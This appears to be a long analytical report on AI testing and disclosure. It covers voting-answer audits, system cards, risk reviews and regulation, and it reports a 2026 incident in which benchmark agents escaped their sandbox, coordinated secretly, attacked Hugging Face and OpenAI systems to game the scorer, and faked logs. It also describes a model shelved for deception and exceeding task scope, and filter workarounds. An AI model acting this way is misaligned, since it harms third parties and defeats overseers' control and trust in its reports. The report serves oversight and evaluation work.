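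Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, adds that 5.9% of answers contained an error that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. That is about four in ten of the faulty answers. The 14% is a performance score, while the 5.9% is closer to a safety score because it counts only errors that could do damage. In one such error, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

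Anthropic disputed the result for Claude. Part of the test had used its developer interface, through which companies such as the bank pay to use the model, and Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there. The non-profit replied that it had found comparable results on the public website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

The objection is reasonable in principle, since a test of the model alone can miss the instructions, search tools and election notices in the product that voters use. Publishing separate error rates for the website and the developer interface, based on the same questions and dates, would settle it. Comparable results on the website would answer the objection. Other companies build products on the developer interface, so a high error rate there would still matter to their users.

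The results here also depend on the scoring rule. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September on a study in which nearly a third of the voting answers were incomplete or outdated. That finding is compatible with the 14%, because "incomplete" is a much easier fault to find than "wrong". An answer that gives the right deadline but omits the need for identification could be marked incomplete but not wrong.

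A benchmark with a fixed answer key would work poorly for election questions because deadlines and candidate lists change. Auditors can keep up with the changes and test the products available to the public that week. But they choose the questions and see only the answers, so they don't know how many voters asked something similar, how many checked an official site, or whether anybody missed a deadline. Companies can also fix their products after an audit is published, which helps voters but soon makes the figures out of date.

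### NIST's field tests

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, announced in 2024, puts the same application through model testing, red-teaming and field testing. In model testing, evaluators check whether the application can do what its developer claims. In field testing, people use it for ordinary purposes and evaluators study the effects, including unplanned benefits and harms.

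The pilot used three deliberately mild scenarios. One application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, another had to plan meals for people with different needs, and the third had to give accurate travel advice. Spoilers stood in for information that a system should not reveal, so testers could study leaks without putting anyone's secrets at risk. Assessors labeled what happened in each conversation, and users answered questions about their experience.

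Using model testing, red-teaming and field testing on the same application helps to locate a problem. If the bank's agent resolves lost-card requests in model testing but not in field testing, the cause is probably how customers talk to it or how they interpret its replies. If it leaks records only in red-teaming, ordinary customers aren't causing the leak, but the bank still needs to fix it before a thief finds it.

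Field testing is expensive, and its users know they are in a test. It also detects rare harms poorly. By the 3/n rule, 300 conversations without a serious failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%. The bank could instead offer the agent to 20,000 customers chosen at random and compare their fraud losses with everyone else's. But if fraudsters normally rob one customer in 10,000 each month, the bank would expect two cases a month in the trial group. If the agent doubled the risk, the bank would expect four, and it couldn't distinguish that increase from chance.

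### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a single incident, but it is useful as evidence of what can happen. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular known flaw in a piece of software and bring back a short code, called a flag, as proof. The benchmark tests cyber performance, and OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs.

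On 26 August, OpenAI published an account of the incident, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR published another the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared internal service, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack. METR attributes roughly 95% of the agents involved to an internal research model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the research model as a prototype that the company never intended to release.

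| Date in July | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | OpenAI's security team opened an incident, then rebuilt the service |
| 8 | Set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | OpenAI had restarted its cyber evaluations |
| 11 | Broke into Hugging Face's servers | OpenAI didn't notice |
| 13 | Made their last significant attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
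| 16 | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, source unknown |
| 19–21 | Gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters | OpenAI received an alert, traced the activity and disclosed its role |

The motive seems to have been to pass the test. Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

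Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without attacking anything. They had also read the benchmark's published materials, which describe a check that the agent used the intended flaw, and they expected to fail it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check for the intended flaw, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. OpenAI would then have recorded a high score for a skill they hadn't shown, which is a validity problem even for a performance test.

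#### Ability

The break-in shows that a group of AI agents can find previously unknown flaws and get into a company's systems without human direction. One event is enough to establish this, as with GPT-6.2 Astra and Zero Energy. Here the target was a working business with its own security staff.

However, the agents showed this ability as a group. They divided up the work, shared tools and continued from where others had stopped. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on their assigned task, because the results would help the others. METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the same milestones, even with a very long run. A benchmark that scores each agent separately wouldn't measure what the agents can do together.

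Nobody knows how often the same agents would succeed if the events ran again, or how many other companies they could have entered, so we can't calculate a success rate from the incident. By 13 July the agents had also failed in their goal of finding a general way to fool the scorer.

#### Behaviour

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unauthorised, and then joined it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. That figure doesn't measure how likely agents in general are to attack strangers, because the agents on the board had already used a channel they weren't meant to have, and most had gone there because they were stuck on an impossible task. Redwood Research's copy of the report gives the number of agents launched as tens of thousands, so only a few per cent used the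 board. Most of the others may never have come across it, so their not taking part is poor evidence of good behaviour.

Some agents did refuse. One wrote that the others' activity was "clearly unethical" and left. Others dropped their objections when another agent on the board told them to go ahead, even though that agent could not authorise it.

The conditions also differed from those of a product. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, and the agents most involved were using unusually large amounts of reasoning. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. How many attacks remain depends on the starting rate. If the model attacked in 5% of runs without those instructions and software, a 100-fold fall would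 leave 500 attacks in a million runs.

OpenAI attributes part of the behaviour to training, where such cheating earned rewards and became more common over one run. METR had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose, so this explanation relies on OpenAI's own analysis.

#### Containment

Tests of dangerous capabilities need the kind of containment that laboratories use for dangerous viruses. OpenAI ran such a test in a sandbox it had tested, but the agents got out through the service that let them install software, which was inside the sandbox and connected to the internet. The sandbox would have failed a data security test.

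OpenAI also had a second safeguard, monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it didn't run them on these evaluations. The company calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods knowing about the incident, and a monitor usually does well on a case its designers have just studied. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol are given tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

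These three findings call for different responses. Better containment would have protected Hugging Face but left the agents just as likely to attempt an attack. Training them to stop when a task is impossible would address that behaviour, but would not prevent attacks that a criminal orders a model to carry out. Neither measure would change what the models can do.

### How far to trust the investigation

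The METR team spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. It took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates and agreed on the seven questions with METR. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had asked for a review of 7 to 13 July only. METR says the agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the material it read dates from 7 July or later. Either way, the review did not cover the misuse of message boards during training or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

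OpenAI could also remove unpublished information from the report. METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where marked. Readers cannot verify this, and METR acknowledges considering how its choices would affect companies' willingness to invite investigators again.

The more unusual problem was the volume of evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to use AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made errors that people took some time to catch, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, their analysis didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR saw no sign that the AI analysts were lying, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed.

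At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain places where an agent had faked the record of its own actions. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious trials, but a convincing one would be hard to detect.

The basic facts are still well supported. Separate reports by OpenAI and METR both describe the impossible tasks, the shared message board and the mistaken belief about scoring. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if the reports were independent, but both relied on OpenAI's records, and OpenAI drew partly on METR's findings.

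### Near misses

Case reports can't show how common a problem is, because people investigate the cases that end badly. Estimating a rate would also require counting the times an agent tried something similar and failed, or succeeded without doing harm. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, described earlier, is closer to a proper count, but it covers only one developer and the cases the search could detect.

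From the first day, the bank could count every transfer to a fraudster that the £5,000 rule stops. A monthly total would show whether a model upgrade had made the agent more likely to attempt these transfers, well before anyone lost their savings.

A count is useful only if it reaches the people who can act on it. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the security incident on 5 July didn't know the message board existed. The security team accidentally wiped the board when it rebuilt the service, and the evaluations started again.

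## How results are reported and who relies on them

People outside an AI company mostly learn about its tests from what the company publishes. A new model usually comes with a launch page that advertises it and a much longer system card. Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they use test results to argue for a conclusion about how dangerous their models are.

A launch page can present performance before safety, while a system card can do the reverse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a launch page from November, covers performance right after the introduction and safety near the end. Its opening lists achievements such as formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. This is good evidence that the model can do such work, but it doesn't show how often the model succeeds. In the company's September system card, for the previous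 version of the same models, performance is the last main chapter and starts on page 166.

### What one system card reports

The September card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos lets approved users do more in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

| | Performance | Safety | Data security |
|---|---|---|---|
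| Place in the card | One chapter, about 40 pages | Most of five chapters, about 115 pages | Nine pages on prompt injection, inside a safety chapter |
| Main measures | Benchmark scores and cost per task | Risk ratings, harmful answers, wrongful refusals, misconduct by agents | Resistance to hidden instructions |
| Compared with | Earlier Claude models and rivals | Anthropic's own thresholds and earlier Claude models | Earlier Claude models |
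| Uncertainty in the summary | Error bars on factual accuracy | Mostly words, such as "weak evidence" and "inconclusive" | None |

Performance results are the easiest to compare across companies, but the companies may not have run the tests in the same way. Anthropic, for example, took most of its rivals' scores from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards. A gap between two companies' scores may therefore come from a difference in test conditions, such as the effort setting.

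A single score can also hide a change that matters to users. When tested on recalling facts from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 did. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, but its net score was only slightly lower, within the margin of error.

The main safety results are judgements about whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had reached the company's first threshold, because it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concluded that the model hadn't reached the second, because it couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. The company holds this view "with some uncertainty", which the summary doesn't quantify.

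In one safety test, Anthropic measured how well a version of the model without safeguards could run an influence campaign, and the score fell in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people. Those are good reasons to doubt the score, but they don't show that the model is below the threshold. A developer that takes precautions unless it can rule out the dangerous level would have to treat this result as a warning.

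Rates need a clear denominator. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, apparently to finish the user's task. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model), but an agent may need hundreds of completions for one job. If a job takes 200 completions, and each has an independent 0.01% chance of such a workaround, about 2% of jobs will include at least one.

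Whether a result looks like progress can depend on which model it is compared with. In an automated audit of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions), Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. A report could accurately describe Mythos 5.1 as safer than its predecessor or as less safe than the same company's Claude Opus 5.

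The card covers data security in the least detail. It reports on prompt injection in coding, computer use and browser use, but none of its headings covers memorized training data or theft of the model's weights, though the company's August risk report has a short section on weight security. Developers have some reason to be brief, because a detailed list of weaknesses would help a thief. They also keep most of their training data secret (Anthropic describes its own as a "proprietary mix"), so outsiders can't search it for benchmark questions or their own records.

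Readers also need to know what result would have led to a different decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, criticizes the system card for the November models for leaving this out. In one exercise, teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 to plan difficult biological work. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The increase suggests growing danger, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which suggests that the danger is still small. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model is below the second biological threshold, but wants to know how high a number would have put it above.

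In the same exercise, 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario said the task would have been impossible without the model in the 16 hours allowed, though this is their opinion rather than a measurement of uplift.

### Results with and without safeguards

A test of the finished product shows how it responds to harmful requests today, but not what would happen if somebody got past the safeguards, or stole the weights and removed the safeguards. To find that out, the developer has to test the model with its safeguards off.

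Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) show in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* why readers need both performance and safety results. They asked four models chemistry questions that measure potentially dangerous knowledge but are mild enough not to trigger safety filters. Then they rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
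|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous when judged only by their knowledge. If compliance is the only measure, o1 looks as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but a thief who stole both models' weights would gain more from o1. Because o1's safety depends more on its safeguards than Gemini 1.5 Pro's does, its developer has more reason to protect the weights and keep testing the safeguards.

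The models are old. The researchers also had no access to versions without safeguards, so the knowledge questions only approximate what those versions could do. Bowen and colleagues found that most companies at the time reported only one of the two kinds of result. Anthropic had reported results for "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, but did not define the term or report results with the safeguards on.

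Anthropic's 2026 card is much better on this point because each section names the version tested, but its descriptions of the versions are still confusing. The summary says Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards", while a later page says it has none. For the test of influence campaigns, Anthropic used another version, called "helpful-only", which was trained without any safeguards. If Mythos still refuses some requests, a low score in a dangerous-capability test might reflect those refusals rather than a lack of ability.

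"With safeguards" can also mean several things. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. It did better on claude.ai, Anthropic's website, because the site adds safety instructions to every conversation. The bank's agent would have such instructions only if the bank wrote them.

### A risk report and its review

A system card describes one release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a broader argument, similar to a safety case. Its chapter on misalignment makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment of a kind nobody has noticed is very unlikely.

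The report's conclusion that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" rests on four claims. They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how Anthropic trained these models, and the company's tests of their behaviour. Each claim is weaker than the conclusion, supporting only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Weaker evidence can add up to a strong case if the sources are fairly independent. But the report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, the evidence from earlier models and from current tests could be wrong for the same reason.

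METR reviewed this chapter in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the models it had in July, and that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They found the safeguards, and the training meant to give the models good values, much less persuasive. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

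The reason for a low risk rating affects how long it will last. A model that is safe because its safeguards work may stay safe after an upgrade if the safeguards keep up, whereas one that is safe only because it can't do much harm becomes less safe with every gain in performance. Anthropic's own rating had already moved from "very low" to "low", which the company attributed to uncertainty after recent incidents in cyber tests. A reader who sees only the word "low" in both Anthropic's report and METR's review would miss how much they disagree about the evidence.

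### Developers

Developers are the first to rely on their own tests. They use the scores during training to see whether a change helped, and before release to decide whether a model is ready.

OpenAI has also begun to use safety tests to decide what it can do inside the company. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to secure its systems and raise its alignment standards. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted one on 28 August under new safety requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that cyber test results had led the company to pause internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that could stop its own staff from using the model. These steps deal with a risk that a test just before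 public release would miss, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly ran on a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

The clearest recent case of safety results outweighing performance results is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) notes that the company had described Astra as state of the art in areas including software engineering, cybersecurity and science. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the new version showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked for without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one testing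 whether it stayed within the authorised scope of a task and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

These are propensity tests, so a high score for coding can't make up for a bad result. The two failings are also worse together. If the bank's agent moved money without permission but reported the transfer, staff could reverse it, but if it described the transfer as something else, they might not find out until the customer complained.

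Comparing a model with its predecessor is a useful check, but a weak standard by itself. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had carried out unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A new version that did so just as often would have passed the comparison despite having the same problem.

OpenAI plans to build future versions of GPT-6 from the same base model while it works on the failings. That is a sensible use of a test, as long as OpenAI checks each new version on scenarios the training team hasn't seen. Otherwise it could end up tuning the model to the evaluation, as the bank might have done with its 400 requests.

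In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) supports the decision but not the process behind it. Jackson argues that governments should assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release, because companies lose money when they delay. Some users had already promised to switch to Anthropic, and competitors might take advantage of the gap. Jackson also doubts that OpenAI can be trusted to report its own failures, because it apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

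Jackson's argument is about a company that wants to release a model despite bad test results. One reader replied that only a product's creator can decide not to release it. A company can withhold its own model, but that doesn't address the case Jackson describes. The Astra decision shows that OpenAI was willing to act on a bad result once. It is poor evidence of what a company with less money, or one further behind its rivals, would do.

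### Regulators

The EU AI Act sets separate testing duties for high-risk systems and for the most powerful general-purpose models. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. The listed uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, sorting job applications and helping decide who gets public benefits.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Accuracy requires a performance test, and the provider must declare the results and metrics in the instructions for use. Robustness means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies. Cybersecurity requires a data security test, and the article lists data poisoning, attacks on confidentiality and inputs designed to fool the model as threats. Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they set beforehand,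 as part of managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

The Act doesn't specify how accurate a system has to be. A credit model that is right 85% of the time may or may not be acceptable, depending on the alternatives and on whom its errors harm. Providers of most listed systems also assess their own compliance, without an outside inspector.

The bank's customer-service agent probably wouldn't be high-risk. If the bank let it decide who gets an overdraft, the duties would apply, because that means judging creditworthiness. But the Act doesn't classify systems that detect financial fraud as high-risk. The accuracy rules therefore wouldn't cover the failure that could cost a customer her life savings, although banking law may.

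Developers of general-purpose models have other duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. These duties concern safety and data security, and none requires the model to perform its tasks well.

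The EU AI Act doesn't set a number for acceptable systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail and names four risks to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. It also calls for outside evaluation in many cases. Anthropic lists the code among the rules its compliance framework covers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's duties on systemic risk, including by running its own tests on a model.

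The US federal approach to testing, including the August 2026 framework, is voluntary. Government testing can still be demanding, and federal evaluators may have classified knowledge about cyber attacks or weapons that a company lacks. But a voluntary scheme can't force a developer to hand over its model, and it doesn't by itself give anyone the power to stop a release.

California requires large developers of advanced models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. For each new model, they must also publish a summary of the results and how much outsiders were involved. The law doesn't prescribe a particular test or pass mark. Developers may remove information to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

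China sets the most specific numerical requirements. A company must assess the security of a generative AI service and file with the authorities before offering it to the Chinese public, if the service could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard, which later became the basis of a national standard, sets out the tests. The company must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The service must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 questions from the bank.

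The standard also tests whether the service refuses the right questions. The service must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Each sample must have at least 300 questions, and at that minimum the service can make up to 15 errors in each.

These tests mainly check what a finished service writes with its filters on. A pass doesn't show what the model could do if someone removed the filters, or whether an agent would go beyond its instructions. The definition of an acceptable answer is also partly political, so a service with a high score may not meet another country's definition of safety. Translation adds to the confusion because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security".

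### Buyers and users

None of these documents certifies that a model is fit for a particular job. The bank would learn from Anthropic's card that the model is strong at professional work and unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe, but it would still have to find out whether its agent can explain a bounced payment to an anxious customer.

The card can help the bank decide what to test. The audit found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, so the bank should include plenty of test callers who claim to be police officers, bank staff or a customer's spouse. The bank should also check how often the model invents a payment date, because it declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5. The model is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has finished a task, which is encouraging for an agent that blocks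 lost cards.

The bank would buy Fable, but many of these results are for Mythos. The two share weights, and Fable's extra safeguards mostly concern biology and cybersecurity, so they probably behave similarly on banking requests. The bank can check this cheaply with its own requests.

The bank also controls much of the result. It built the lookup tool in Versions B and C itself, so no developer's report could have included a warning about it. A contract might require the supplier to disclose which model version it tested, announce changes before they take effect, and report incidents. The bank could then rerun its tests after each upgrade.

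Ordinary users can't run 400 test requests before asking a chatbot about a rash or a tax form. They need tests of the product they use, with results for the kind of question they have. Developers' system cards contain some of this information, but they are too long for most people to read.

### Outside testing

Anthropic ran most of the tests in its September card itself. A company that tests its own model may miss problems even if it is honest, because the people who built the model tend to share assumptions about how it could fail. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives this as a reason for bringing in outside testers. Outside testers can also have skills that a developer lacks, and can test several companies' models in the same way.

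OpenAI uses outsiders in three ways. Some run their own tests on a model before release. Others review the company's methods, which can make sense when an experiment needs more computing power than an outsider has. When OpenAI trained an open model to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst case, it adopted some of the changes that reviewers recommended. Finally, specialists test the model on problems from their field and rate how much it would help a novice.

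Critics can reasonably object that outsiders see too little. METR's recent work on Anthropic shows how much the access can vary.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| September, Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research | Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, and 10 working days with the model | Could review and edit | Consistent with Anthropic's rating of low risk |
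| October, misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but removed nothing | Risk low, mainly because capabilities were limited |
| November, automated AI research | A private risk report and extensive unpublished data | Could redact unpublished information, and did | Risk low, but models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

In September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and ran only a few tests itself. Anthropic's card accurately describes this as "external testing", but readers could think METR had repeated the company's work. The October review describes itself as "relatively lightweight".

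OpenAI has given some testers deeper access. Some received models with fewer safeguards, and others could read a model's reasoning to look for deception or deliberate underperformance. But what testers learn from deeper access is harder to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that important evidence was missing, but readers can't check that evidence. A second reviewer with the same access, perhaps from a government, could check the conclusions without making the evidence public.

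Even outside assessors with enough access may not be fully independent of the developer. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the results. Some decline payment, and METR did its September work unpaid. Refusing payment removes one pressure, but the developer still chooses whom to invite back. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, testers need its written approval before they publish results from an unreleased model, but they have more freedom with versions that are already public. They are therefore most restricted just before a release, when a bad result could make the most difference.

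Outsiders have published sharp criticism under terms that let a company veto the whole text. Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions when Anthropic reviewed their text under such terms. This is good evidence that the arrangement can work, but it doesn't show how often it fails, because nobody outside would see a vetoed review. A tester with a guaranteed right to publish its conclusions, even without the evidence behind them, would be easier to trust.

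Assessing models only at release is also limiting because companies use them internally for weeks or months beforehand, and never release some of them. METR (2026) argues that, for risks from misalignment, assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising than assessing a single model at release. Regular assessments would cover models used internally, though a dangerous one could still appear between assessments. A company could reduce that risk by agreeing to call in the assessors after a large jump in capability.

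Even a tester with full access and no restrictions has to decide who carries the burden of proof. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. This finding doesn't mean the risk was high. A weak argument is a reason to wait or add precautions if the company has to show that its model is safe, but the company can carry on if critics have to show that it is dangerous.

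The November work raised the same issue more urgently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it "plausible" that the July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed when it released the 5.2 models, but the company decided not to.

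An early warning threshold is meant to be reached before a model becomes dangerous, so acting on a plausible crossing might mean closer monitoring or tighter security while the model stays on sale. If the warning turns out to be false, those precautions cost much less than a cancelled release. Developers could fairly object to a burden of proof that demanded certainty, since it would block every release: no current method can show that a large model is safe in all circumstances.

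## How the public learns what AI tests mean

Few people outside the industry read system cards. Most hear about a test from a launch announcement, a leaderboard, a news story or a government statement, and compare the result with what they have seen a chatbot do. These accounts shorten the result and can easily leave out the conditions of the test. The launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 is a useful example because journalists reported both its benchmark scores and its safety results.

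### From OpenAI's documents to the headlines

The most striking performance figure in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, is for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. The new model scores 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8%. According to a footnote, OpenAI ran Astra through its own software with two settings changed to match real use better. OpenAI didn't make the changes specifically for this test, but the footnote mentions only Astra. If Sol ran with the usual settings, that difference may account for some of the 92-point gap. The announcement also gives each model's best score at any effort setting.

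The next day, The Next Web published *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), a fair headline for the ARC-AGI-3 result. But in OpenAI's own table, Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, barely above Sol's 60.9 and below three Claude models, the best of which scored 65.7. Readers would not guess this from the headline or from OpenAI's opening description of Astra as "the world’s most intelligent and aligned model".

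The main safety figure came from a test that OpenAI built after the break-in at Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and records whether it attacks anything outside the authorised target. Sol, running without the safeguards of the finished product, did so in 48.2% of cases, and Astra did so in none. Fast Company Middle East reported most of what the announcement contained, including the figures and the condition about safeguards, and attributed the result to OpenAI. But neither the article nor the announcement gives the number of runs behind the 0%, so readers can't calculate how high Astra's true rate could be.

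The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that six days after the launch, when the launch stories were already out, the company added a warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarified how the test relates to Astra's training, which matters because a model trained on similar cases might behave well in the test and worse elsewhere. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding that it had set up the test wrongly. Anyone who had copied the old scores would have had to notice the correction to update them.

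Some headlines also made a capability sound like a propensity. The Next Web's headline went on to say that the model "admits it is better at hiding". OpenAI had found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor in tests where the model was told to evade monitoring, but the headline left out that instruction. It also attributed the admission to the model, when OpenAI had made it.

TechRadar's headline for Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, ends by claiming that OpenAI released the model anyway "because it took 'years of research and big bets'". In the announcement, that phrase describes the work that went into Astra, not the reason for its release. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls Astra OpenAI's "first Critical-rated cybersecurity model". A reader who doesn't know that Critical is the highest level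 on OpenAI's danger scale could mistake this for a good review of a security product.

OpenAI's announcement makes that mistake easy. In one sentence, OpenAI celebrates Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and its 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The ExploitBench score is partly a warning, and it is also less reliable than it looks because Astra may have learned about those flaws in training. Astra scored 39% on a new version of the test built from flaws of the previous three months.

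A short summary of the system card could easily omit two further conditions. OpenAI built many of its safety tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from programs told to defeat earlier GPT models, so Sol's much lower refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks partly reflects the choice of prompts. But half of those prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra, which is some evidence that the improvement is real.

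### Comparison tables and everyday use

Developers put conditions in small print even when they decide what a comparison means. In a table on its product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic reports that its model scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%. According to a note below the table, each lab's scores come from different tasks, so the 15-point lead may only mean that Anthropic's tasks were easier. The 76.3% is also Mythos 5.2's score, although it appears in the column for Fable 5.2, the version most customers can buy. Anthropic labels the figure correctly, but a screenshot of the table could leave out the note.

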